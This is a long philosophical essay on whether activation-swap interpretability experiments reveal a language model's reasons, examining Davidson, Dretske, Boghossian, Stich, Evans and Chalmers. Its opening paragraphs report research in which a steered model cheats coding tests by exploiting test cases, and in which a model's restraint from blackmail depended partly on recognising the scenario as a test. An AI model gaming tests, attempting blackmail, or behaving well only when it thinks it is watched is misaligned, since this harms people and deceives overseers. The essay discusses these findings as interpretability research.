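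The emotion may leave no trace in the text. In another experiment, the model had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which required an unrealistic speed. It could report the problem or cheat with a shortcut that worked for the test cases but could fail on other inputs. On one such task, it cheated 30% of the time normally and every time when the researchers added the "desperate" direction. They found no clear signs of desperation in the example they published. The steered model began with the same sensible solution as the unsteered one and failed the same test, but then it searched the test cases for a pattern it could exploit. Here too, the "desperate" direction helped cause the cheating but wasn't one of the considerations the model gave.

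Gurnee and colleagues used a similar blackmail scenario to remove a possible consideration, that the situation isn't real. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readouts while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

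Whether a threat is real bears on how to respond to it, so "this scenario is staged" could serve as a premise in the model's reasoning in a way that "desperate" could not. But it could support restraint for two different reasons: blackmailing a fictional executive would achieve nothing, and misbehaving in front of an examiner may have bad consequences. Removing the words takes away the basis for both reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which, if either, influenced the model.

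Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model's good behaviour may have depended in part on recognising the test. It can't have depended on this entirely, because the model still refused in most of the altered runs, reasoning in writing that blackmail would be unethical whatever its situation. The researchers compared these runs only with an unaltered model, not with one from which they had removed as many unrelated directions, so general disruption could account for some of the 13 attempts.

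## What theories of acting for a reason require beyond causation

Changing an internal state can change a model's answer, but most philosophers would say that this alone doesn't make what the state represents the model's reason. They disagree about what else acting for a reason requires. They developed their theories with people in mind, but most are specific enough about an agent's inner states to apply to the Dallas question and the dinner request.

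Two swaps will serve as test cases. In the Dallas swap, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In the hypothetical dinner swap, researchers change the model's representations so that it represents dish B as containing peanuts and dish A, the satay, as free of them, and the model switches from B to A.

### A belief and an aim

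Donald Davidson set out the best-known causal theory in a 1963 essay. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004), a person's reason for an action consists of a pro-attitude, meaning a desire or some other favourable attitude, toward actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Together they must cause the action and rationalise it, which means showing what made it reasonable from the person's point of view. Suppose someone flips a switch to light a room and so alerts a burglar. The person wanted to light the room and believed the switch would do it, but had no such desire or belief about a burglar, so they turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally.

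Davidson included causation because someone can have a reason for an action, perform the action, and still not do it for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, but members of the government may also own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Either fact would make sense of a minister's vote for the tax. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that only causation can distinguish the reason a person acted on from the other reasons the person had.

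A network could represent that Dallas is in Texas and still reach "Austin" by the shortcut, just as the minister could know about obesity and vote for the sake of the shares. Swapping out the Texas representation bears on this problem, because if the answer changes, the representation is at least able to affect it.

In the dinner case, the desire would be something like wanting to give the guest a safe meal, and the belief would be that B is the safe dish. Swapping the peanuts changes whatever plays the role of the belief, but it doesn't show whether anything plays the role of the desire. The network might go from "peanuts" to "not this dish" without any aim that makes the step sensible.

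Davidson's theory fits the Dallas case less well. The pair behind writing "Austin" would be the aim of completing the sentence correctly and the belief that "Austin" does so. Texas is only one of the grounds for that belief, so under this theory both swaps are partial evidence. Even a complete pair wouldn't guarantee an intentional act. Davidson later gave the example of a climber who wants to be rid of his companion's weight and believes that letting go of the rope would do it. The desire and belief could unnerve him so much that he lets go without meaning to.

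Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, argues that acting for a reason also requires an aim. On this account, giving someone's reason means identifying what the person seeks to achieve, as when a woman says she drove downtown to get a haircut. The aim needn't be a consequence of the action. Someone who resigns from a job she got unfairly may expect only bad results and still aim to act honestly.

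Bridges denies, however, that a reason must explain why the person chose this option over all the others. A model's reason for choosing a dish can be that it contains no peanuts, even if two other dishes on the menu contain none either. The model could therefore still have had a reason even if an experiment found no internal state favouring that dish over the other two.

Davidson took a person's reason to be their belief and pro-attitude, whereas most philosophers now take it to be what the person believes. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, defends the older view. Mary, asked why she is going to London, says "because John is there". Many philosophers conclude that her reason is a fact about John. Freitag replies that Mary is expressing her belief about John, not reporting what explains her trip. She would be reporting an explanation if she said that certain neurons had fired. The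 dispute matters little here, because both sides generally accept that Mary must have the belief to give this reason sincerely. On either view, a model would need something that plays the role of believing that satay contains peanuts.

### Why a state came to control the output

Davidson's theory requires a belief to cause the action, but it doesn't explain how the belief's content could matter to what it causes. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) approaches this problem by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger produce that effect. When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the heater, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's work, which explains why a drop in temperature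 turns on the heater rather than the radio.

Dretske argues that facts about what an internal state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger the behaviour. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. A brain state occurs when the light is on, and as the rat learns over many trials, this state comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the light. What the state indicates then helps explain why it causes the rat to press.

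A similar account of the Dallas case is plausible. Activity along the Texas direction triggers "Austin". The structuring cause would lie in training, which strengthened the connection from this activity to "Austin" because doing so improved the model's predictions. It improved them because the activity tended to occur when a text concerned Texas. If so, the activity came to promote "Austin" because it indicated that the text concerned Texas.

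The swap shows what the internal state does now, not how it came to do it, so it directly tests only the trigger. It still gives indirect evidence about the structuring cause, because replacements for Texas led to the matching capitals too consistently for coincidence, and what the internal states indicated during training is a good explanation of the match. Experiments that follow a network through training give more direct evidence. The eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts, for example, memorised answers first and developed a reusable representation of the middle item later.

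The dinner case shows why the history matters. Training might have connected a state to avoiding a dish because the state marked dishes that contain peanuts, or because it marked dishes that menus warn allergic people about. The dinner swap could succeed in both cases, but the fact that the state indicated peanuts would be the structuring cause only in the first.

Critics have objected that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters on a particular occasion, which was the question. It is also hard to say exactly what a state indicates. The Texas state might indicate Texas, or just text with a Texan vocabulary. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects instead that meanings may help explain behaviour even if they aren't causally relevant to it.

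Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that reasons explain only learned behaviour. Natural selection can wire a moth to dive when it hears a bat, but its ancestors' survival explains that wiring, not anything that the internal state triggering the dive has indicated in this moth. Training a network is closer to learning than to natural selection in this respect, because it adjusts a single system in response to that system's own errors.

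A state may have a suitable structuring cause and still not be a reason. For example, early visual experience tunes the states that register differences between the two eyes' images, and does so because of what those states indicate, but they are still only causal steps. So evidence about training would support the claim that a model's intermediate states have content more strongly than the claim that they are its reasons.

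Butterfill describes a more radical way of giving function a role. Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Mentalists, as Butterfill calls them, say that Ashwin's reason is whichever of these facts is the content of the belief he acts on. Teleologists, also Butterfill's term, say that it is whichever fact must hold for the mechanism behind his purchase to achieve its purpose in the normal way.

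On the teleological view, the peanuts could be the model's reason if the mechanism that produced "B" normally keeps guests safe only because the dishes it avoids contain peanuts. Knowing what any one activation represents would not settle the question, so a swap would only be evidence of how the mechanism works. Butterfill thinks each view is right about a different kind of purposive action.

### Taking the premise to support the conclusion

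Paul Boghossian argues in *What is inference?* (2012) that inference requires more of the agent than having some beliefs that cause another. In his example of inference, a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and he concludes that they are wet. By contrast, a habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, without the person inferring the second from the first.

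Boghossian concludes that an inference must meet the taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of this. The condition explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's last theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person who hasn't seen a proof can't infer it directly from the axioms, because they can't see the axioms as supporting it.

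In the Dallas case, the model would have to take the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas to jointly support the answer "Austin". The dinner case involves practical reasoning, which Boghossian sets aside in this paper, but his view extends naturally to it: the model would have to take the peanuts in the satay to count against serving it to this guest.

A swap shows that changing a premise changes the conclusion, but not that the model takes the premise to support the conclusion. A network that only associated each state with its capital would also answer "Sacramento" after the swap. A successful swap is therefore weak, partial evidence that the model meets the taking condition. It helps show that the answer depends on the premise, but the depressed person's association involves the same kind of dependence.

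The model might not even have to believe the premise. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, suggests distinguishing inference in general from coming to a conclusion. People also reason from suppositions, as when someone works out what would follow if Dallas were in California, and a model continuing a story could do the same.

### The regress

The taking condition threatens to make inference impossible, a problem that goes back to a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. If taking is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, the thinker seems to need another inference to apply it:

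1. These premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet.
2. The premises are true.
3. So the streets are wet.

If taking the premises to support the conclusion itself required an inference, that inference would require another taking, and so on without end. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) separates two forms of the problem. The ingress regress concerns how a thinker could come to take the premises to support the conclusion without having inferred that they do. The egress regress concerns how the taking could then lead to the conclusion without a further inference.

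In the earlier paper, Boghossian rejects several ways to avoid the problem. One is that a person takes the premises to support the conclusion if the person would cite them when asked. He replies that what a person would say can be good evidence of a reason, but can't be what makes it the reason. This reply applies well to language models, since Claude said it had carried the 1 when its network had added the numbers another way.

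Another proposal is that inferring is following a rule. Suppose someone has a rule of answering every email immediately. To apply it, the person seems to infer from the rule and an email's arrival that they should answer now. Following the rule then requires an inference, which would itself be a case of following a rule, so the regress returns. An automatic mechanism could apply the rule, but Boghossian thinks this describes only fast, automatic thought, not reasoning a person actively performs. In 2012 he concluded that it may be impossible to analyze rule-following any further.

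By 2018, Boghossian thought that both regresses had solutions. On his view, a thinker can see by intuition, without inference, that the premises support the conclusion. Taking the premises to support the conclusion can then guide the thinker without a further inference, as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left can guide the stroke. In quick inferences this taking is tacit, like an experienced user's grasp of how to unlock a phone.

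Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, isn't convinced by the tennis player example. Besides having the conditional intention, the player has to believe that the ball is now coming to the left. Together these produce an intention to hit a backhand now, which looks like a very fast inference.

Whether a language model can meet the taking condition depends largely on how little taking can involve. Shea describes the difficulty as meeting the condition without an explicit belief about one's own beliefs. Some philosophers think a rule built into a system's architecture is enough for tacit taking. If they are right, the connections that lead from states to capitals might qualify, and swaps that revealed a general rule would be much better evidence. But a rule that operates this way is close to the automatic mechanism that Boghossian considered insufficient.

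Boghossian also argues that machines can't infer at all, because people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, but at most their designers, builders or users. If he is right, a swap can't show that a model inferred anything. But the argument is brief and depends on the further claim that only someone responsible for a piece of reasoning can have inferred anything.

### Inferring without taking

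Smithies argues that the taking condition excludes too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" has apparently inferred who is there, but probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. We don't hold toddlers responsible for their reasoning or their actions, yet they act for reasons. Adults can also infer without consciously thinking about support. Someone may go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing the friend will.

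The condition is even less plausible for reasons in general. According to Smithies, a child can choose chocolate ice cream for the reason that she likes it, without representing her liking it as a reason to choose it. If acting for a reason always required taking something to be a reason, most of what young children do would not count.

Smithies also doubts that the condition explains what is missing in the depressed person. On the most natural reading of the example, this person already believed that the world is full of suffering, and the thought about fun only brought the belief to mind. Adding a taking state needn't produce an inference either. The person might mistakenly take having fun to support the claim about suffering, and this might trigger, merely by association, a belief that he is the King of Spain.

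On this theory, an explicit representation of "Texas supports Austin" is neither necessary nor sufficient for Texas to be the model's reason for answering "Austin". The answer must rest on Texas as a conclusion rests on a premise, which requires more than Texas triggering the answer by association. Smithies doubts that this relation can be defined in simpler terms, so the theory provides no experimental test for it. The swap is partial evidence of the relation, and it is stronger evidence here than under the taking condition because the model doesn't have to represent the support.

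In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel also drops the requirement that people be able to tell by reflection what they are responding to and why. On this view, a model that gives a wrong account of its own arithmetic could still have made an inference.

### Responding to reasons without deliberating

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use the regress argument about deliberation to show that people can respond to reasons without deliberating. They see deliberation as a tool for improving an ability people already have. Their view therefore allows us to look for a model's reasons in a single forward pass.

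Theories of acting for a reason require that a person's beliefs and desires cause the action because they make it reasonable. The action therefore depends on how the contents of the belief and the desire fit together. For example, a cook who wants to rescue a bland soup and believes that salt will help adds salt. If the cook had believed that lemon would help instead, the cook would have added lemon. If the cook had wanted to spoil the soup, the same belief about salt would not have made adding it reasonable.

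This is a demanding form of causation by content, in which a state has its effect because of what it represents. A swap tests for it better than ablation does, because a swap puts in new content. The arithmetic experiment with Claude is an especially good example, because the same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced. The Dallas swap has the same form, though its evidence comes from fewer kinds of step.

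On this theory, a set of successful swaps is strong partial evidence, because it shows that the output changes with the content of the belief, but it provides little evidence about desire. In the dinner case, an experimenter would also have to show that the same peanut representation makes the model more likely to choose dish A when the aim changes.

The question is harder on Arpaly and Schroeder's account of desire, in which wanting something is, roughly, having a learning system that treats it as a reward. Developers use rewards to train models, but a finished model usually answers with fixed weights. It is unclear whether such a model wants the guest to be safe in this sense, or only behaves in ways that were rewarded during training.

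### Acting for a reason as a competence

Errol Lord and Susanne Mantel explain acting for a reason as the exercise of a competence, an ability to get something right across a range of circumstances. For example, a competent archer can hit targets at different distances and in light wind, so a beginner's single hit doesn't show competence.

Mantel divides the competence into three parts. In the dinner case, the model would have to:

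- represent the fact that the satay contains peanuts
- be moved by that representation toward what the fact favours, which is avoiding the satay
- carry this out by answering "B"

Mantel requires the agent's motivation to follow what the fact really favours. An agent can meet this requirement without thinking of the fact as a reason, or even having the concept of a reason.

Lord describes the competence as know-how. To act for a good reason, a person must know a fact and know how to use it as the reason it is. In the experiments with invented facts, Llama 3 8B had learned both facts in each chain but couldn't combine them without written reasoning, so it had the knowledge but lacked this particular know-how.

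Both accounts are mainly about good reasons, where the consideration is true and favours the action. They need to be extended to cover a model that wrongly represents dish B as the one with peanuts and answers "A". A natural extension is to say that the model exercises the same competence but starts from a false representation.

One successful swap is weak evidence of a competence, since it might have succeeded by luck. Success across a varied set of swaps is much stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps between countries, for instance, changed Claude's answers to several kinds of question. Their swaps between number words failed, but this isn't strong evidence that Claude can't reason with numbers, because the intervention may not have changed the representation that the network uses.

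For the dinner request, the range of circumstances has to include a guest who wants peanuts and a dish B that contains something more dangerous. The swap changes neither the guest nor the aim, so on a competence account it is partial evidence even when it works every time.

### Reasons as part of a pattern

The theories so far connect a reason to particular states or abilities inside the agent. Interpretivists instead hold that a person has a certain reason if attributing it makes the best sense of what the person does and would do. On this view, the reason need not correspond to any single inner event.

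According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that giving a reason shows how an action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that this is separate from giving a cause. Davidson rejected the separation but agreed that interpreters must attribute beliefs and desires together, as parts of a largely rational whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a version of this view that applies to machines. He held that if treating a system as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do, the system has the beliefs and desires that the predictions rely on.

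For the Dallas case, an interpretivist would look at whether the model also gives the right time zone and governor, and whether it corrects someone who puts Dallas in Oklahoma. For the dinner case, they would look at whether it asks about the sauce on dish B, and whether it drops its objection to satay on learning that the allergy is to shellfish. If these responses form a coherent pattern, the peanuts can be the model's reason whether or not a probe can find a representation of them.

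For an interpretivist, then, it doesn't matter that a successful swap is evidence of an inner cause. The swap can still be evidence about the pattern, as when replacing one country changes the answers to several questions at once. But an interpretivist could learn about it more directly by asking the unaltered model more questions.

The main objection to interpretivism is Davidson's argument about causes. Obesity and the shares both make sense of the minister's vote, so fitting the vote into a rational pattern doesn't identify the minister's reason. An interpretivist can widen the pattern to include whether the minister would still support the tax after selling the shares. This sort of test can work for models too, as when researchers changed the user's hint about the cosine.

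However, a wider pattern of answers may not settle every case. A network with a well-learned shortcut and a network that represents Texas as an intermediate step could give the same answers to every question anyone is likely to ask. An interpretivist may accept that both have the same reason. Anyone who thinks only one answered because Dallas is in Texas will need evidence about the networks' internal processing.

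### The demands that recur

None of these theories treats a single successful swap as sufficient. The table compares what they require.

| Account | A goal | Sensitivity to support | Causation by content | A successful swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A pro-attitude | The belief and pro-attitude must rationalise the act | The belief must cause the act, but the role of its content is unexplained | Partial evidence |
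| Dretske | A desire, in the full theory | Comes from learning | What the state indicates explains why it gained control | Partial and indirect evidence |
| Boghossian | Working out what follows | The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion | Not enough | Weak partial evidence, or beside the point for machines |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | A desire | The act must depend on what makes it reasonable | Required | Strong partial evidence if the effect is systematic |
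| Lord and Mantel | Motivation toward what the fact favours | An ability that holds across circumstances | Required as part of the ability | Partial evidence, better with variety |
| Interpretivism | Attributed from behaviour | Shown by the whole pattern | Not required | Beside the point |

The three demands are separate. The minister who votes for the sake of the shares may also want to reduce obesity and see that the tax would help, but that consideration doesn't cause the vote. The depressed person's thoughts affect one another because of their content, but the first doesn't support the second. A network could respond correctly to what the peanuts imply about a dish, for example by listing the dish's ingredients, without having a goal to which the peanuts are relevant.

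Existing swap experiments give the strongest evidence that the content of an intermediate concept causes the output. They give some evidence that the model is sensitive to whether that content supports the output, mainly where the support is factual, as in geography and arithmetic. They provide the least evidence about goals, because the prompt usually fixes the task and researchers change only the intermediate concept. This gap is minor in the Dallas case, since Texas supports "Austin" whatever anyone wants, but serious in the dinner case, where which choice the peanuts support depends on the aim.

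## Whether an internal state belongs to the agent or only to a subsystem

A model's representation of Texas may be like the states in early vision, which guide people's behaviour without supplying their reasons. Some of those states register the edges of objects, for example, and help cause the belief that a cup is within reach, but nobody believes this for the reason that an edge detector fired. Set out in steps, the objection to calling Texas the model's reason is:

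1. Some states inside a person represent features of the world and cause beliefs because of what they represent, yet those features are not among the person's reasons.
2. They are not the person's reasons because the states belong to a subsystem and not to the person.
3. The experiments on intermediate concepts show at most that a state represents Texas and causes the answer "Austin" because of what it represents.
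4. So the experiments don't show that Texas is the model's reason.

The conclusion is only that the evidence doesn't establish that Texas is the model's reason, so it could still be the reason. Few people would dispute the example from vision, so the argument depends on what makes a state belong to a person, and on whether the experiments have shown more than the third step allows.

### Two levels of explanation

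The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "subpersonal" in 1969. Personal explanations concern what people feel, think and do, while subpersonal ones concern their parts, such as the brain. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, recalls Dennett's example of pain. Once we have said that a woman is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react, we have said all we can about her as a person. If we go on to describe her nerves, we are no longer talking about her pain.

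Hornsby argues that reasons belong only to the personal level. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, your thought makes the action understandable, and no account of your neurons could make it understandable in that way. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a model's reasons among its activations. A swap could still support the claim that the model would have said "Sacramento" if it had thought Dallas was in California, but only if we were already justified in saying that the model thinks.

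Dennett's distinction can be read differently. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson explains that Dennett was defending psychologists who described parts of people in mental terms, for instance as evaluating information. Critics objected that explaining an intelligent person by intelligent parts leads to a regress. Dennett replied that each level of parts can be less intelligent than the one above, until the parts are simple enough to describe without mental terms.

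Drayson stresses that Dennett distinguished two kinds of explanation, not two kinds of state, so one state could feature in both. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor hold that having a belief just is being in a certain computational state. If they are right, a pattern in the residual stream could also be a belief. Calling the model's representation of Texas "only a vector" therefore doesn't show that it belongs only to a subsystem. To show that, one would need a reason to think the vector is more like an edge detector's output than like a belief.

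### What separates beliefs from the states behind them

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, offers a way to tell an agent's states from those of a subsystem. Subdoxastic states help cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves. In one of Stich's examples, people look at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. If the experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch appears in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but the viewers can't say why the patch looks nearer or farther away.

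According to Stich, beliefs have two features that such states lack. The first is access. When cooperative adults are asked about something they believe, they can normally say that they believe it, and they become conscious of believing it. The second is inferential integration, which means that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

Stich uses grammar to illustrate integration. Suppose your brain stores a grammatical rule that you use whenever you speak, and you also believe that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. You won't conclude that he is mistaken, although a linguist who believed the rule would draw that conclusion at once.

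Subdoxastic states may still take part in inference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference from the retina onward, and that we believe whatever we use in inference, so even stimulation of the retina would count as a belief. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference, but argues that states other than beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, a network could infer "Austin" from Texas even if the state representing Texas was not one of the model's beliefs.

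### How widely a model can use Texas

A two-hop question tests a single path, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A narrow subsystem for geography could do this, so a correct answer is little evidence of integration, even if swapping the intermediate state changes the answer as expected. The Jacobian lens experiments give stronger evidence, because a single swap of one country for another changed Claude's answers to several kinds of question, as did a swap of the language it had inferred from a passage. The states that register differences between the two eyes' images don't have such wide-ranging effects.

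The range has limits, however, since the swaps between number words failed. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts also resemble the speaker with the stored rule, since they had both premises but could combine them only in writing. The facts were therefore isolated within a single forward pass but not across several. Whether the facts count as integrated depends on whether the agent is the network during one pass or something that lasts longer.

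Even a state that is widely used may not be a belief. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes a food is poisonous could act on that belief in countless ways, such as keeping the food from their family, slipping it to an enemy, or taking tiny doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and it now stays away.

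In the dinner request, if a model's peanut representation does nothing except steer allergic guests away from satay, it is like the rat's state. Calling it a belief would explain more if the same representation also led the model to recommend satay to someone who loves peanuts, or to tell the cook to wash the pan before making dish B.

Evans also described how one state could underlie many abilities without being a belief. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker might have a separate disposition for each sentence, or 20 states, one for each word, each used to understand ten sentences. If the speaker forgot a name and stopped understanding all ten sentences containing it at once, that would suggest 20 states. Evans called such states tacit knowledge but denied that they were beliefs, because they serve only one purpose, understanding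 sentences.

The country swaps are evidence of the same kind. When one change alters the answers about capital, language and continent together, all three answers probably depend on a single state. By Evans's standard, that state could still belong to a subsystem that only supplies facts about countries. Evidence that the state can serve different aims would count against this, but the experiments have mostly varied the question rather than the aim.

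### Report as a stand-in for consciousness

Stich's other feature, access, is harder to test because it involves conscious experience, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model has any. They can test whether a model can report an internal state. The representation of Texas seems to be reportable, since models readily say which US state Dallas is in. Claude's method of addition seems not to be, because Claude described a different method. In that respect, the method resembles the grammatical rules that speakers follow but often can't state.

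But asking can create a belief instead of revealing one. Stich discusses an experiment in which men saw two nearly identical photographs of a face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. They found the retouched face more attractive but usually couldn't say what was different. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking people for their mother's maiden name brings up one they already had.

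Asking a model has the same problem, because the question starts a new forward pass, which may be the first to represent Texas. For example, when Claude continued a passage with regular line breaks, the lens detected the line length only if the prompt asked about it. A model could also correctly report that Dallas is in Texas without drawing on the state that produced "Austin", because the fact is common knowledge. A single intervention that changed both the answer and the report would be better evidence.

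Being able to report a state is also different from being conscious of it. As Stich points out, temporarily paralysed people can be aware of what they believe without being able to say it. Conversely, a camera can display the distance at which it has focused, but nobody would say it has a belief about distance.

How much this gap matters depends on which feature makes a state a belief. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues against relying on integration. In its example, you are ready to judge that a grammatical rule holds, and you believe that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but you are not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. It is natural to say that you believe the rule and are reasoning badly. If conscious access makes a state a belief, no experiment on how widely a model uses its representation of Texas can settle whether the model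 believes anything about Texas.

Making consciousness the test also has problems. Drayson (2024) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction* that we can credit people with the belief that oranges are not green even if they have never thought about it. Their behavior supports this, for instance if they leave the oranges behind when asked to pick out green fruit. On this approach, experiments on models can provide relevant evidence, although philosophers disagree about how much integration is enough and whether reflexes count.

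### Recombining concepts

Evans also imposed the Generality Constraint, under which anyone who can think that Dallas is in Texas must also be able to think that Dallas is in Ohio and that Houston is in Texas, provided they have the concepts of Ohio and Houston. An edge detector clearly fails this test, because it can signal an edge at one place in the visual field but not that the edge was there yesterday or that a friend is standing behind it.

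*Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) shows that the constraint can be strict or lenient in three respects: what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, and how many of the possible combinations a thinker must manage. The constraint is implausible if it is strict in all three and nearly trivial if it is lenient in all three. Evans conceded that people's thinking may only approximate it as an ideal, and *The generality of particular thought* also defends only a weak version. It would be unfair to hold models to a version that people fail.

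Language models can write any of these sentences, but that doesn't settle whether their internal states recombine. Swap experiments show that later layers can use a state representing California where they would normally receive one representing Texas, but the researchers did the recombining in those experiments.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes more direct evidence from Feng and colleagues. They had a model read about a small invented world, then used one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to match the names to the countries. Together, the probes could recover a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy, because the vectors for connected items share values in a particular part of the activation space. Unlike the Dallas graph, this result shows a representation of who or what is where, but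 only for a few types of fact in simple texts.

Chalmers also discusses contrary evidence from an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change spread to related answers, and the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who thought the tower was in Rome could get from Rome to the tower as well as from the tower to Rome. Findings like this come from models several years old, and newer models may do better.

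### Attributing attitudes from internal evidence

Chalmers proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. A list of active concepts isn't enough, since it doesn't show how the concepts are related. Identifying a complete proposition isn't enough either, because the model could judge it true, aim to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

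The long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A more ambitious version would also record which attitudes helped produce which others. For the dinner request, it might list the judgement that satay contains peanuts and the goal of keeping the guest safe, with links from both to the choice of B. No current method comes close to producing such a log, because probes find only the propositions that researchers choose in advance, sparse autoencoders mainly find concepts, and written reasoning is often inaccurate.

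Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind, to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. This makes the programme easier to pursue, but the visual system, which is only part of a person, would also have generalised attitudes to edges. A log of a model's generalised attitudes would list candidates for its reasons without distinguishing the model's own attitudes from those of its parts.

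Another proposal concerns understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Beckmann and Queloz, distinguishes three kinds, each building on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. For instance, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball.
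- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a rule that connects them.

Beckmann and Queloz support the bridge example with evidence that the feature responds most strongly only to that bridge and that amplifying it makes the model bring up the bridge constantly. Both tests help establish what a feature represents, but passing them doesn't show that a concept belongs to the agent. An edge detector can also respond specifically to edges under varied lighting and affect what a person sees. The later two kinds are more relevant because they involve facts and rules. Beckmann and Queloz also think that models understand in a radically different way from people, since several mechanisms can work on the same task in parallel, like the two routes from Dallas to "Austin".

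Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representation and action separately. They argue that language models meet philosophers' main conditions for representing the world, because the models' internal states carry information about it, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selective process, in this case training. For example, after researchers trained a small model only on lists of Othello moves, a probe could read the contents of each board square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

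Edge detectors also carry information, affect behaviour and have been shaped by natural selection. Of the five conditions, sensible reasoning best distinguishes beliefs from such states. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have desires, which would require stable dispositions to act toward goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive evidence of these dispositions, and the swap experiments don't settle the question either.

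### A formal account of neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply the word "reason" directly to neurons. They run a network on a sample of inputs and list a neuron's activation on each one. This list is the neuron's reasons vector. To calculate how strongly the neuron favours a proposition, they start with the odds that the proposition is true of an input from the sample, then multiply the weight of each input by e raised to the neuron's activation on it. The strength is

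strength = ½ ln(new odds ÷ old odds)

Suppose the sample has four prompts, two about Texas and two about other states, and a neuron's activation is 2 on the Texas prompts and 0 on the others. The odds of Texas start at 1. Each Texas prompt has a weight of e², or about 7.4, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The new odds are therefore 7.4, and the strength is ½ ln 7.4, or 1. A negative strength would mean that the neuron counts against Texas.

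Interventions give the numbers some support. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Hornischer and Leitgeb picked the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly favoured a given digit. They then changed those neurons' activations on images of other digits to try to make the network name that digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

The method gives a precise sense in which a state can count for or against a proposition, and it lets researchers add up the contributions of many neurons. But every neuron has a reasons vector, and so would every cell in a retina. These reasons are evidence that a state provides, and the method doesn't determine whether anyone believes or acts on it. The method also covers only reasons for belief, so it applies more naturally to the Dallas example than to the dinner request.

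### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods of this kind are too fragile to show what a model believes, wants or intends. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says in court and has to fit with the lawyer's other claims, so a probe could easily misclassify it as belief. The difference shows in other settings, such as when a friend asks for the lawyer's honest opinion.

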